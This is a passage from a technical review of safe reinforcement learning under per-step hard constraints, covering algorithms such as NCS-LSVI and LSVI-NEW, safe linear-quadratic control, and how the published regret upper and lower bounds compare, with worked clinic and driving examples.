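(8d/ε²)·log(dH/δ)  and  (2d/ε²)·(16β₂²/ι² − λ)

The first expression ensures that the random actions cover all directions evenly enough. For d = 5, H = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it is 4,000 × log 1,500, or about 29,000 episodes.

So many episodes are necessary because small deviations from the safe action provide little information. Each adds only ε² = 0.01 to the Gram matrix, spread over four directions. After 29,000 episodes, the proof guarantees only as much information in each direction as 29 observations at a distance of 1 would provide.

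The second expression ensures that the uncertainty is below ι/4, and in this example it is always larger than the first. With λ = 1, the radius β₂ is at least √5 even without noise. Since ι must be less than τ, and τ is at most 1, the second expression is at least 79,000. It is more than 319,000 if τ = 0.5, and about 8 million if ι = 0.1.

A smaller ε or ι makes the Local Point Assumption easier to satisfy but lengthens the first phase. Halving either one roughly quadruples the second expression. In slides on the paper, Roknilamouki and colleagues list as an open question whether a term proportional to 1/(ε²ι²) is unavoidable.

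### The regret formula

For features of length at most 1 and λ = 1, the last line of the regret proof gives the bound

K′H + 2H√((K−K′)H log(d(K−K′)H/δ)) + 2(β₁H + β₂H²/τ)√(2(K−K′)d log(1+2K/d))

The first term allows for the loss of all reward during exploration. With 319,000 exploratory episodes of three steps, this term is about 957,000. The other terms bound the regret in the second phase. Since β₁ is of order dH, the part containing β₁ is of order √(d³H⁴K).

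The theorem as printed in the preprint multiplies the last term by another H, which would make the regret of order √(d³H⁶K). This appears to be a misprint, because the extra factor is missing from the last line of the theorem's proof, and Roknilamouki and colleagues give √(d³H⁴K), with additional factors that depend on τ, in the abstract in the 2025 conference proceedings. That abstract leaves out the exploration term, which does not affect the rate as K grows but can dominate in a run of realistic length.

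### The merging experiment

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested NCS-LSVI on a simulated version of the intersection. An episode has three steps, and the aim is to get the car as far as possible towards its goal. The algorithm controls the car's acceleration in two directions, but how strongly the car will respond is unknown in advance. The best policy is to accelerate and merge before the other car arrives, while the known safe policy keeps the car almost stationary.

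The agent has to learn to stay in its lane, which means keeping its sideways position between −0.3 and 1/3. It does not have to learn to avoid collisions. A separate pretrained module blocks all first-step actions that would result in a speed between 1/16 and 1/4, which creates the gap in the action set.

The simulations used ε = 0.1 with 1, 300 or 2,000 exploratory episodes. The car never left its lane in any of them. With 2,000 exploratory episodes, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. The appendix gives the total number of episodes as 1,000, which cannot be correct for this run.

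The 2,000 episodes are far fewer than the 29,000 calculated above, although the experiment has six features instead of five and the paper does not report its δ. For six features and δ = 0.01, the first expression alone requires about 36,000 episodes. The result suggests that much less exploration can be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover it.

The experiment does not quite satisfy the Local Point Assumption either. Four of the six features describe the car's position and speed, and only two describe the action. In any one state, the available feature vectors therefore form a set of at most two dimensions, which cannot contain the five-dimensional ball that the assumption requires. A weaker assumption would probably be enough here, because the agent only needs data in the directions in which its actions can differ. The agent also chose its actions from a grid with a spacing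 of 1/8, which contains no balls or segments.

In a summary for a general audience, Roknilamouki and colleagues emphasise that the system completed every route without a collision. The collision-avoidance module was responsible for this. The experiment shows that NCS-LSVI itself learned to merge without leaving its lane.

The second simulation had no other car and no collision-avoidance module, so the action set had no gap, and the exploration phase was skipped. The car again stayed in its lane, and regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. This agrees with the theorem for star-convex sets, although results from a single environment are not enough to establish that the shape of the action set made the difference.

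## When states as well as actions can be unsafe

Amani and colleagues assume that every state has a safe action, so their agent can certify the actions at each step without looking ahead. This assumption fails in many environments. A car heading for a wall at high speed has no safe action left, even if every press of the accelerator was harmless at the time. To avoid such states, the agent has to consider where an action can lead as well as whether the action itself meets the safety limit.

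### A drug that leads to a dead end

Suppose each patient has three visits, the limit is again 0.5, and a patient can be in one of four conditions:

| Condition | Treatment | Expected severity | Condition at the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | None | 0 | Ill |
| Ill | Drug A | 0.3 | Recovered or ill |
| Ill | Drug B | 0.2 | Recovered (80%) or tolerant (20%) |
| Recovered | None | 0 | Recovered |
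| Tolerant | Drug B | 0.4 | Dependent |
| Tolerant | None | 0.6 | Ill |
| Dependent | Drug B | 0.7 | Dependent |
| Dependent | None | 0.8 | Ill |

Drug B has milder side effects than drug A, so a doctor considering only the current visit would call it safe. But if a patient is tolerant at the second visit, the only acceptable treatment is more of drug B. At the third visit this patient is dependent, and both options exceed the limit.

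Zuo and colleagues define safety in such environments by working backwards. After the last step, every state counts as safe. At each earlier step, an action is safe if its cost is at most τ and every state it can lead to is safe at the next step. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action. For the clinic this gives:

- **Visit 3:** every condition except dependence is safe.
- **Visit 2:** tolerance is now unsafe as well, because drug B leads to dependence and stopping it exceeds the limit.
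- **Visit 1:** drug B is unsafe because it can lead to tolerance. The doctor may only give drug A or no treatment.

The clinic is still allowed to give an ill patient drug B at the second visit, because tolerance is safe at the third. This patient could become dependent after the last visit, a period the model does not cover. The clinic would have to declare some final conditions unsafe to prevent this.

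The definition also does not depend on how likely each outcome is. Drug B would be unsafe at the first visit even if it made only one patient in a million tolerant.

### Can a linear MDP contain avoidable states?

Shi, Liang and Shroff argue in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that the linear MDP is unsuitable for this problem. They say that an agent in a linear MDP can eventually reach any state from any other, a property they call ergodicity, which would mean that no algorithm could avoid the unsafe states.

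The premise is false in general. Jin and colleagues show that every tabular MDP is a linear MDP, so the four-condition clinic is a linear MDP with eight features, one for each row of the table. In this clinic, an ill patient who receives no drug never becomes tolerant or dependent.

The argument is closer to the truth when actions share features. The probability of reaching a given state is linear in the features and cannot be negative. If a full dose of drug B makes 20% of patients tolerant and the dose can vary, the linear model implies that a fraction x of the full dose makes 20x% of them tolerant. Every positive dose is therefore unsafe at the first visit. Moving an action towards the safe one gradually lowers its safety cost, but the risk of a dead end stays above zero until the action is the safe one.

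The Local Point Assumption of Roknilamouki and colleagues, which places a small ball of available actions around the safe one, has a stronger consequence. It rules out dead ends that the safe action avoids but another action reaches. If the safe action never leads to some state, the probability of reaching that state is zero at the centre of the ball and nonnegative throughout it. A linear function with this property is zero on the whole hyperplane, so no action in any state can lead there at that step.

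### The linear mixture model

Shi and colleagues use a linear mixture MDP instead, in which the features also depend on the next state:

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a,s′), μₕ⟩,  cₕ(s,a,s′) = ⟨φ(s,a,s′), γₕ⟩

The agent knows the features φ(s,a,s′) and, in this version, the rewards, but has to learn the vectors μₕ and γₕ. For example, two medical models might predict different probabilities for a patient's next condition, with the true probabilities being a weighted average of the two. The predictions are then the features, and the weights are the unknown vector. In a linear MDP, by contrast, μₕ is an unknown function of the next state.

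*Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that the two models are different, although both include all tabular MDPs. Avoidable states are therefore not a reason to prefer the mixture model, whose advantage is that the cost can depend on where an action leads. The mixture model needs more features to represent a tabular MDP, one for every combination of state, action and next state.

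A cost that depends on the next state allows a much stricter limit. Shi and colleagues require cₕ(s,a,s′) ≤ τ for every next state with positive probability. In Amani and colleagues' Frozen Lake experiment, a move with a 5% risk of ending in a hazard was acceptable. If the cost depends on the next state, ending in the hazard has a cost of 1, and the agent may not make any move that could end there.

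### Safe subgraphs and known next states

A deterministic policy and a starting state determine which states the agent can reach at each step. These states and the actions the policy takes in them form the policy's subgraph. The subgraph is safe if every transition in it respects the limit, and the agent may use only policies with safe subgraphs. In the clinic, the policy of never treating anyone has a very small subgraph, which contains only ill patients.

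The agent must know one safe subgraph in advance, along with the cost of one transition at each step. This corresponds to the known safe action but requires less knowledge. The doctor must know that leaving ill patients untreated is safe, but doesn't need to know a safe treatment for tolerant patients, because they never appear under this policy.

In return, the agent has no guaranteed fallback once it leaves the known subgraph. Before giving drug A, the doctor must certify that some treatment is safe for recovered patients, despite having seen only ill ones. This is possible only if the two groups share features. If every transition has its own feature, data on ill patients provide no information about recovered ones, and the doctor can never leave the known subgraph.

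Shi and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. They call this assumption necessary for two reasons. If the agent wrongly believes that an action can lead to a dead end, it never takes that action, and it loses reward in every episode if the action is the best one. If it overlooks a dead end that an action can lead to, it may end up there.

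Data cannot replace this knowledge, because no number of trials proves that an outcome is impossible. If 300 patients take a drug and none becomes tolerant, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of tolerance is still about 1%. But the agent does not need the exact list of possible next states. The list can include extra states as long as none of them makes a good action look unsafe.

### How LSVI-NEW certifies states

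LSVI-NEW, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues, is short for "Least-Square Value Iteration by lookiNg ahEad and peeking backWard". It first spends K′ episodes in the known subgraph. Before each later episode, it works backwards from the last step and does the following at each step:

1. It estimates the cost of every transition with the projection formula and adds β times the uncertainty to get a worst-case cost.
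2. It certifies an action if the worst-case cost is at most τ for every possible next state and all these states are certified for the next step. A state is certified if it has at least one certified action.
3. It estimates future values by regression.
4. It adds four bonuses to the value of each certified action.

The agent then plays the episode, taking the certified action with the highest estimated value in each state.

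Suppose drug A has a worst-case severity of 0.45 at the first visit, but leaving a recovered patient untreated at the second visit still has a worst-case severity of 0.6 because the doctor has little data. The doctor cannot certify recovered patients at the second visit, and so is not allowed to give drug A at the first, even though A is within the limit.

The safety proof is an induction over the same steps. If the confidence ellipsoids contain the true cost vectors, every certified action at the last step is safe. At each earlier step, the first test guarantees that the current transition respects the limit, and the second guarantees that the agent can continue safely from the state it reaches.

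The regression also avoids the problem that invalidated the 2021 proof for SLUCB-QVI. For each earlier episode, LSVI-NEW uses the value function V computed before that episode. The regression target is V(s′), and the features are the sum of φ(s,a,s′)V(s′) over all possible next states. Since the agent fixed V before it observed s′, the ordinary ellipsoid bound applies, and the proof needs no covering argument for V. A confidence radius of order H√d should be enough for this regression. Shi and colleagues use one of order dH, which makes their regret bound larger by a factor of √d.

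### Three additional bonuses

The first of the four bonuses is the usual one for uncertain value estimates. The other three compensate for the reward the agent loses by being cautious.

The transition bonus is proportional to the largest cost uncertainty among an action's possible next states. It has the same purpose as the enlarged bonus in SLUCB-QVI, but it must use the most uncertain next state because the limit applies to all of them.

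The future bonus depends on the largest cost uncertainty of any transition that can occur later in the episode. In the example above, the doctor may know the severity of drug A precisely but still be unable to prescribe it because they know too little about recovered patients. The transition bonus for A would be close to zero, so it would not encourage the doctor to learn more about those patients. The future bonus raises the value of states from which the agent can still learn about uncertain later transitions.

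The past bonus depends on the cost uncertainty of the first action in the episode. A cautious first action can lead to completely different states from those the best policy visits, and the bonus compensates for this difference at all later steps. As printed, the formula uses the first action of the current episode, which the agent chooses only after it has computed all the values. The agent could avoid this circularity by making a separate plan for each possible first action.

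### Optimism across different states

The regret proofs for LSVI-UCB and SLUCB-QVI show that the agent's estimated value is at least the true optimal value in every state. This argument fails when states can be unsafe, because the best policy may lead to recovered patients at the second visit when the agent has not certified any treatment for them and so has no value estimate for that state.

Shi and colleagues replace this property with two weaker ones. They consider the states that the agent's current policy visits, along with the certified states that have a certified action whose features are close to those of the best policy.

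- If the best policy visits one of these states, the agent's estimate for it is at least its true optimal value.
- If the best policy visits a state s outside this group, and the group contains a state ŝ that the best policy does not visit, the estimate for ŝ is at least the true optimal value of s.

The second property compares two states, so the bonuses must cover the difference between them. Every episode starts in the same state, so the two properties together imply that the estimate for the whole episode is at least the value of the best safe policy. The rest of the proof bounds the sum of the bonuses in the usual way.

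In the proof, each estimated value is a maximum over actions close to those of the best policy. The agent cannot compute this maximum directly because it does not know the best policy.

### The regret bound and its conditions

With high probability, the regret of LSVI-NEW is at most of order

dH³√(dK)/(τ − c₀ − Δ)

up to logarithms, where c₀ is the highest of the known costs in the known subgraph. This is the same order as the published bound for SLUCB-QVI, except for the new quantity Δ. It is the largest distance between the features of two possible next states of the same action, multiplied by a bound L on the lengths of μₕ and γₕ.

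The bound is meaningful only if Δ is smaller than the safety gap τ − c₀. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the costs of two possible outcomes of an action differ by at most Δ. If an action can either go well at no cost or cause a crash with a cost of 1, Δ is therefore at least 1, and the bound is not meaningful with a gap of 0.5. The bound also excludes the four-condition clinic if every transition has its own feature, because two such features are √2 apart and L is at least 1, so Δ is greater than any threshold between 0 and 1. The safety guarantee still holds in these cases because it does not depend on Δ.

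The theorem also requires a version of star-convexity for the features of all possible next states. A second added condition is that rewards and later features change only slightly when the current action's features change slightly. Without this second condition, an action close to the best one could still lead to a much worse future. In the published version, the second condition also implies that the known policy earns at least a fixed fraction of the best policy's reward at every step, so a clinic where untreated patients gain nothing does not satisfy it.

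The theorem sets the length of the initial phase, K′, to 4βD√T·log(d/p), where p is the failure probability and D bounds the length of the regression features. The definitions imply that βD is at least H√d. For d = 5, H = 3, K = 10,000 and p = 1%, K′ is at least 28,900, almost three times the length of the run. With the same d, H and p, the agent would leave the known subgraph only in runs of more than about 83,000 episodes. The phase also helps little if the known policy always produces the same transition, because the projection removes that transition's direction from the data.

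Shi and colleagues used the same d, H and K in their synthetic experiment, so they must have chosen a shorter initial phase. In a second experiment, a robot crossed a 10 × 10 map with rocks and cliffs, and its movements could deviate from its commands. The table shows the average reward and the share of episodes with a violation:

| Algorithm | Synthetic: reward | Synthetic: violations | Robot: reward | Robot: violations |
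|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-NEW | 1.53 | 0% | 53.6 | 0% |
| SLUCB-QVI | 1.59 | 83% | 54.9 | 71% |
| UCRL (no safety limit) | 1.78 | 91% | 59.6 | 81% |
| sMDP (for deterministic transitions) | 0.85 | 0% | 33.1 | 0% |

LSVI-NEW earned almost as much reward as SLUCB-QVI, without any violations. SLUCB-QVI's violations show that certifying each step separately can fail in an environment with dead ends. They do not contradict the algorithm's safety guarantee, which assumes that every state has a safe action.

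### Deterministic transitions

Earlier work on unsafe states assumed that each action leads to exactly one next state. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause studied this case in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). Starting from a set of states known to be safe, their agent expands the set with states that meet three conditions:

- the data show that the state is safe;
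- the agent can reach it from the current set;
- the agent can return from it to the current set through safe states, possibly in several steps.

The last condition keeps the agent from getting stuck in a state without safe actions. It is stricter than the condition in LSVI-NEW, which only requires a safe path to the end of the episode. A robot that is never reset needs a way back to continue exploring, but a clinic doesn't, because each new patient starts a new episode.

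In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), the agent also starts from a known set of safe states and has to learn both rewards and safety. It models both with Gaussian processes, which predict the reward and safety of an unvisited state from similar states and measure the uncertainty of each prediction. The Gaussian processes have the same role as the linear features in LSVI-NEW.

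With deterministic transitions, one outcome is enough for the agent to learn where an action leads, and Δ is zero. The agent only has to learn which states are safe.

### Keeping a linear system within limits

Control theory has its own version of the problem, in which the state is a number or a vector that must stay within limits. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study the one-dimensional case:

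xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + noise

For example, x could be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and u the amount of heating or cooling. The agent does not know a and b. It receives a penalty of qx² + ru² at every step, and its regret is the additional penalty compared with a good controller that knows a and b. The expected next state, ax + bu, must stay between two limits at every step with high probability. This is equivalent to slightly wider limits on the state itself if the noise is bounded, but no controller could guarantee any limits on the state if the noise is unbounded.

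Schiffer and Janson compare the agent with truncated linear controllers. Such a controller sets u = −Kx unless this would take the expected next state beyond a limit, in which case it sets u so that the expected next state is exactly at the limit. Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.5, K = 0.4 and the limits are ±2 degrees. When the state is 4 degrees above the target, the linear rule gives u = −1.6 and an expected next state of 2.8. The truncated controller uses u = −3.2, which brings the expected next state down to 2.

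The agent first explores for about √T steps with a known safe controller and small random changes, which gives estimates of a and b with an error of order T^(−1/4). It then proceeds in one of two ways:

- If the noise rarely pushes the system to the limits, the agent uses the best unconstrained controller for its estimates and corrects it when necessary. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes a correction at about 10% of steps, and each one costs about 0.1. The total is about 100, or √T.
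- If the noise often pushes the system to the limits, the agent updates its estimates as it goes along and always allows for the remaining error. The limits now help it learn. Under a purely linear rule, the expected next state is (a − bK)x, so the data reveal only a − bK. When the controller aims at a limit instead, u is no longer proportional to x, and the agent can estimate a and b separately. The error then shrinks like 1/√t.

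In both cases the regret is of order √T, the best possible rate. Earlier algorithms had regret of order T^(2/3), although they also covered systems with several dimensions. Schiffer and Janson's previous paper, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator: Generalized Baselines* (2024), gives a general framework for choosing the controllers used for comparison. The 2025 paper shows that truncated linear controllers satisfy the framework's assumptions.

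The one-dimensional system has limits on its state, but a safe action always exists because u = −(a/b)x brings the expected next state back to the target from any state. The agent only has to find a safe action. In higher dimensions, a single action may not be able to bring the expected state back to the target. For example, a driver controls a car's acceleration and can't immediately change its position. Schiffer and Janson note that with unbounded noise, it isn't clear how to define safety for such systems.

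*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) achieves regret of order √T in several dimensions with a weaker safety requirement. At each step, the state and control must respect the limits with probability at least 1−δ, averaged over all possible histories. The agent picks an optimistic target for the covariance of states and controls, then scales it back towards the covariance of a known safe policy until it can certify that the result meets the requirement. With δ = 5%, the system may be outside a limit at 500 of 10,000 steps on average. The agent also need not react when the system is already close to a limit.

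### What an agent would have to know in practice

The list of possible next states is most realistic for engineered systems. A robot on a grid may slip by one square but not by five, and a designer can write this down. In medicine the list would be very long and would include severe deterioration after almost every treatment, and even after no treatment. If a patient who deteriorates has no acceptable option, no safe subgraph exists and the theory does not apply.

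A clinic could ignore outcomes with a probability below one in a million. Over 10,000 patients with four visits each, ignoring them would add at most a 4% risk that one occurs. But to show from data alone that an outcome is this rare, the clinic would need about three million patients without a case, for each treatment and condition.

The alternative is to learn the possible next states by trial and accept some violations. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) does this for environments with finitely many states and a cost that depends only on the state. Its algorithm's total violation is of order √(ST) for S states. Zuo and colleagues extend the approach to costs that also depend on the action. Their algorithm, SVAE, assumes that an action can lead only to states it has already led to, and uses the lowest plausible cost for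 each action. It requires only that a safe policy exists from the starting state. Its total violation is of order H√(SAK) for A actions, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with K.

Rare dead ends take a long time to discover this way. Zuo and colleagues measure the difficulty of ruling out an action by the inverse square of the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. If the action is unsafe only because of where it leads, they divide the difficulty of recognising the dead end by the probability of reaching it. For drug B at the first visit, the result is about 680 when 20% of patients become tolerant and about 13,600 when 1% do. Up to constants and logarithms, this is the number of patients who would receive the drug before the doctor could rule it out.

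## How much regret the constraint adds

The best regret bound so far for a per-step limit in a linear MDP is the LSVI-UCB bound plus a term that grows as the safety gap τ − c₀ shrinks. The size of this term is easy to misjudge because the papers use different notation and their abstracts do not always match their theorems. The known lower bounds are far smaller, so it is unclear how much of the term is unavoidable.

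### The rates in common notation

In the table, g = τ − c₀ is the safety gap, r* is the reward of the best safe action, and r₀ is that of the known safe action. All bounds omit constants and logarithms. In the last three rows, H = 1 and K is the number of rounds.

| Algorithm | Main safety assumptions | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | No limit | d^(3/2)H²√K | – |
| LSVI-UCB++ | No limit | dH^(3/2)√K, plus terms without K | – |
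| SLUCB-QVI, as published in 2021 | Known safe action in every state, star-convex features | d^(3/2)H³√K/g | None |
| Corrected 2025 algorithm | The same, with equal costs for all known safe actions | d^(3/2)H²√K + dH²√K/g | None |
| NCS-LSVI | Local Point Assumption instead of star-convexity | The same, plus d²H/(ε²ι²) | None |
| LSVI-NEW | Known safe subgraph and possible next states | d^(3/2)H³√K/(g−Δ) | None |
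| LSVI-AE | Safe actions exist but are unknown | d^(3/2)H²√K | Order √K |
| LC-LUCB | Known safe action, star-convex features | (1 + (1−r₀)/g)·d√K | None |
| S-COLTS | Known safe action, convex features | (1 + (r*−r₀)/g)·d^(3/2)√K | None |
| DOSS | Some action is safe | d√K | d√K |

"None" means no violations with high probability. Among the algorithms with a safety limit, only LSVI-AE and DOSS have regret bounds that do not depend on the gap, and both allow violations.

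### A factor of H inside κ

Amani and colleagues give the regret of SLUCB-QVI as κ√(d³H³T) and describe it as nearly matching the best algorithms without a safety limit. They call κ a constant that characterises the constraint. But κ = 2H/(τ−c₀) + 1, so it grows with the length of the episode. With T = HK, and keeping only the larger part of κ, the bound becomes

(2H/(τ−c₀)) · √(d³H⁴K) = 2d^(3/2)H³√K/(τ−c₀)

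Without a limit the rate is d^(3/2)H²√K, so the constraint adds a factor of H as well as the factor 1/(τ−c₀).

The full theorem gives the same result. Its main term, ignoring a logarithmic factor, is (1+κ)β√(2dHT). Since β is of order dH and √(dHT) equals H√(dK), this term is of order κd^(3/2)H²√K. An agent without a safety limit has κ = 1, so for the same β, the limit multiplies the main term by (1+κ)/2 = 1 + H/(τ−c₀). If the gap τ−c₀ is 0.1, this factor is 41 for episodes of four steps and 401 for episodes of 40 steps.

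Replacing the H in κ with the number of steps remaining would roughly halve the added regret for long episodes, but the bound would still grow as H³.

### Expanding the corrected bound

For star-convex features, a safe action of zero cost and λ = 1, the theorem of Roknilamouki and colleagues bounds the regret by

2H√(KH log(dKH/δ)) + 2(β₁H + 3β₂H²/(τL))√(2dK log(1+K/d))

where L is a bound on the length of the features. The radius for values, β₁, is of order dH, and the radius for costs, β₂, is of order √d. Up to logarithms and with L = 1, the two parts of the second term are therefore

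d^(3/2)H²√K + dH²√K/τ

The first term is the LSVI-UCB rate, and the second is the regret that the safety limit adds. The paper's abstract instead multiplies all of √(d³H⁴K) by 1 + 1/τ, which implies a safety term of d^(3/2)H²√K/τ. The theorem's safety term is smaller by a factor of √d.

The safety term is small because H/τ multiplies only the radius for costs. In SLUCB-QVI it multiplies the much larger radius for values.

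The table below gives the bounds for d = 25, τ = 0.1 and a safe action of zero cost. The last column shows when each bound falls below HK, the most any agent can lose.

| Bound | Regret | Relative to LSVI-UCB, H = 4 | Episodes needed, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | 125H²√K | 1 | 250,000 |
| SLUCB-QVI | 1,250H³√K | 40 | 400 million |
| 2025 theorem, expanded | 375H²√K | 3 | 2.25 million |
| 2025 abstract | 1,375H²√K | 11 | 30 million |

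These figures omit constants that affect the ratios. The theorem has an extra factor of 3 in the safety term and an unspecified constant in β₁. If that constant were 1, the ratio in the third row would be 7 instead of 3. Either way, the 2025 bound is much closer to the unconstrained rate than the 2021 bound is, and its ratio to that rate does not grow with H.

The safety term is smaller than the ordinary one when τ is above 1/√d, which is 0.2 in this example. But LSVI-UCB is no longer the best algorithm for learning without a safety limit. For d = 25 and H = 4, the leading term for LSVI-UCB++, which Zhang and colleagues describe as nearly minimax-optimal, is 200√K. The expanded safe bound is 30 times as large, at 6,000√K. Basing a safe algorithm on the newer method might reduce the ordinary part of that bound, but 4,000√K of it comes from the safety term.

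### A lower bound for the one-step case

Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound for safe linear bandits. Let τ, c₀ and r₀ lie between 0 and 1, and let

B = max{ d√T/(8e²), (1−r₀)/(21(τ−c₀)²) }

If T is at least d−1 and at least 168eB/(1−r₀), then for every algorithm there are reward and cost vectors for which its regret is at least B.

The first expression is a lower bound for linear bandits without a limit. The second comes from a problem in which the agent has to find out whether a promising action is safe. Each action is a mix of treatments whose fractions add up to one, and the limit applies to the average cost of the mix. In each round, one treatment drawn according to these fractions determines the outcome. Let c = τ − c₀ and u = (1−r₀)/7. A simplified version has three treatments and two possible cases:

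| Treatment | Reward | Cost in case 1 | Cost in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (known to be safe) | r₀ | τ−c | τ−c |
| Strong | r₀+7u | τ+2c | τ+2c |
| New | r₀+3u | τ+2c | τ−c |

The argument has four steps:

1. In case 1, every safe mix must contain at least two thirds of the standard treatment. The best mix adds one third of the strong treatment.
2. In case 2, the best mix is two thirds new and one third strong. An agent that still uses the standard treatment at least half of the time loses at least 1.5u per round, so it has to find out which case it is in.
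3. Only the cost of the new treatment differs between the cases, by 3c. If the noise is Gaussian with scale 1, telling the cases apart reliably enough requires an average of at least 1/(9c²) trials of the new treatment in case 1.
4. In case 1, each of these trials takes the place of the strong treatment and loses a reward of 4u. The total loss is at least 4u/(9c²), or about (1−r₀)/(16c²), which is slightly more than the theorem requires.

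The published proof understates how informative each trial is and omits the best mix in case 2. The stated bound still holds when both errors are corrected.

### A lower bound for many steps

For many steps, *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* states that every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

R = max{ dH√K/(16√2), H/(24(τ−c₀−Δ)²) }

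in some environment, provided that K ≥ 32R. Here c₀ is the known cost at the first step, and Δ is the bound from the analysis of LSVI-NEW on how much the costs of an action's possible outcomes can differ.

The proof of the second expression adapts the bandit argument but uses separate actions instead of mixes. It counts how often a safe algorithm takes the action that the agent has to investigate, but this action is unsafe in the first of the proof's two environments. An algorithm that respects the per-step limit can hardly ever take it, so the algorithm cannot discover that the action is safe in the second environment. Its regret in the second environment grows in proportion to K, as in the example with the unsplittable tablet.

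The inequality therefore holds for these environments, but the example violates the star-convexity that the upper bound for LSVI-NEW requires. The transitions are also deterministic, so Δ is zero and the proof does not show that regret must depend on Δ.

For star-convex sets, we can recover a bound of order H/(τ−c₀)² by placing a separate copy of Pacchiano and colleagues' problem at each of the H steps. The agent then has to investigate a new treatment H times, once for each step's cost vector. This works if the run is long enough and the safe action's reward is not close to 1.

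### Why an additive term does not settle the question

Both papers correctly argue from their lower bounds that regret must depend on the safety gap, but the dependence they prove is additive. In the example, the agent has to investigate the new treatment only once, which adds about 1/c² to the regret, and it can use what it learned for the rest of the run. The upper bounds for hard enforcement instead multiply √K by 1/g.

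For a linear bandit with d = 25, r₀ = 0.2 and a million rounds, the first expression in Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound is 423. The second is 3.8 when the gap is 0.1 and 381 when it is 0.01. The lower bound therefore stays at 423 as the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, while LC-LUCB's bonus multiplier rises from 4.2 to 161.

A hypothetical algorithm with a regret of d√T + (1−r₀)/g² would have a regret of 25,000 + 80 at a gap of 0.1. The LC-LUCB rate, (1 + (1−r₀)/g)·d√T, is 225,000. Both are consistent with the lower bound, so given these results, the regret that the safety constraint unavoidably adds could be 0.3% or 800% of the unconstrained rate. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the square in their lower bound is optimal.

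The same problem affects the claim that LSVI-NEW is near-optimal. Shi and colleagues state that its regret matches their lower bound within a factor of H²√d. For a fixed gap and large K, the ratio of the two rates is

[d^(3/2)H³√K/(g−Δ)] / [dH√K] = H²√d/(g−Δ)

With d = 25, H = 4 and g − Δ = 0.1, the stated factor is 80 but the actual ratio is 800. The two agree only if we treat g − Δ as a constant. Shi and colleagues expect sharper concentration inequalities to narrow the difference. These inequalities improve the dependence on H in problems without a safety limit, but they would not by themselves remove the factor 1/(g − Δ).

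Hard enforcement can change how fast regret grows. Gangrade and Saligrama cite a 2024 result by Gangrade and others that for every method, there are one-step problems in which either the reward shortfall or the total violation is at least of order √T. Hard enforcement keeps the violation at zero, so the shortfall in those problems must be at least of order √T. They note that soft enforcement can keep the shortfall to order d²log²T when the action set is a polytope. Without a safety limit, regret can also be logarithmic when the best action is better than all others by a clear margin. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order dH³ log K divided by this margin in every such linear MDP.

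### When the limit costs little

In the one-step case, the regret that the safety limit adds depends on (r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀), the difference in reward between the optimal action and the known safe action, divided by how far the known safe action is below the limit. The added regret is small if the known safe action is nearly optimal or far below the limit.

The published many-step bounds do not improve when the known safe action is a good one, because their proofs allow for a loss of up to H. The proofs would still work if this H were replaced by V, an upper bound on how much the best safe action can gain over the known safe action in any state. The safety term would then be dHV√K/τ instead of dH²√K/τ. For example, if an existing treatment is always within 0.4 of the best one over four visits (V = 0.4, H = 4), the safety term would be ten times smaller. The agent would have to know V in advance.

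A small gap does not necessarily increase regret, because a stricter limit can also reduce the reward that can be lost. Suppose the clinic sees each patient once, a dose of x has a reward of 0.2 + 0.6x, and the doctor always gives the largest certified dose. As in the earlier example, assume that β = 2 and the noise averages out. The "excluded reward" is the difference in reward between giving everyone a full dose and giving everyone the best safe dose.

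| Severity at full dose | Limit | Best safe reward | Regret, 10,000 patients | Regret, 1 million patients | Excluded reward, 1 million patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 240 | 2,400 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 130 | 2,400 | 570,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

Reducing the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 does not increase regret, because the gap and the reward at stake both fall to a tenth of their original size and their ratio stays at 0.6. LC-LUCB's multiplier still rises from 4.2 to 33 because it uses 1 in place of r*. In the hard problem in Pacchiano and colleagues' proof, by contrast, the treatments' costs move closer together as the gap shrinks, but their rewards do not.

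In the last row of the table, the optimum has slack because the cost of the full dose is 0.1 below the limit. The doctor certifies this dose as safe after about 570 patients, and regret then stops growing. In the first two rows, the best safe dose lies exactly at the limit, and regret keeps growing like √T.

Existing regret bounds for many-step problems do not improve when the safety constraint has slack, because the algorithms keep the enlarged bonus for the whole run. In principle, an agent could drop the extra bonus for a state once it had certified the best safe action there, but it would need a way to detect this.

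### Reward that regret does not count

The values in the last column of the table are much larger than the regret in the first two rows. With a limit of 0.5, learning reduces the clinic's total reward by 2,400 over a million patients, while the limit itself reduces it by 300,000. Regret includes only the first amount, because it compares the agent with the best policy that respects the limit. No learning algorithm can reduce the second amount without breaking the limit.

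Low regret therefore does not mean that a limit has little effect on reward. If the drug comes only as a full-strength tablet with a severity of 1, a doctor who never prescribes it has zero regret under a per-step limit of 0.5, with a reward of 0.2 per patient. If the limit applied only to the average severity under a randomised policy, the doctor could toss a coin to decide whether to prescribe and achieve an average reward of 0.5. A doctor who never prescribes would then have a regret of 0.3 per patient, although the treatment is the same.

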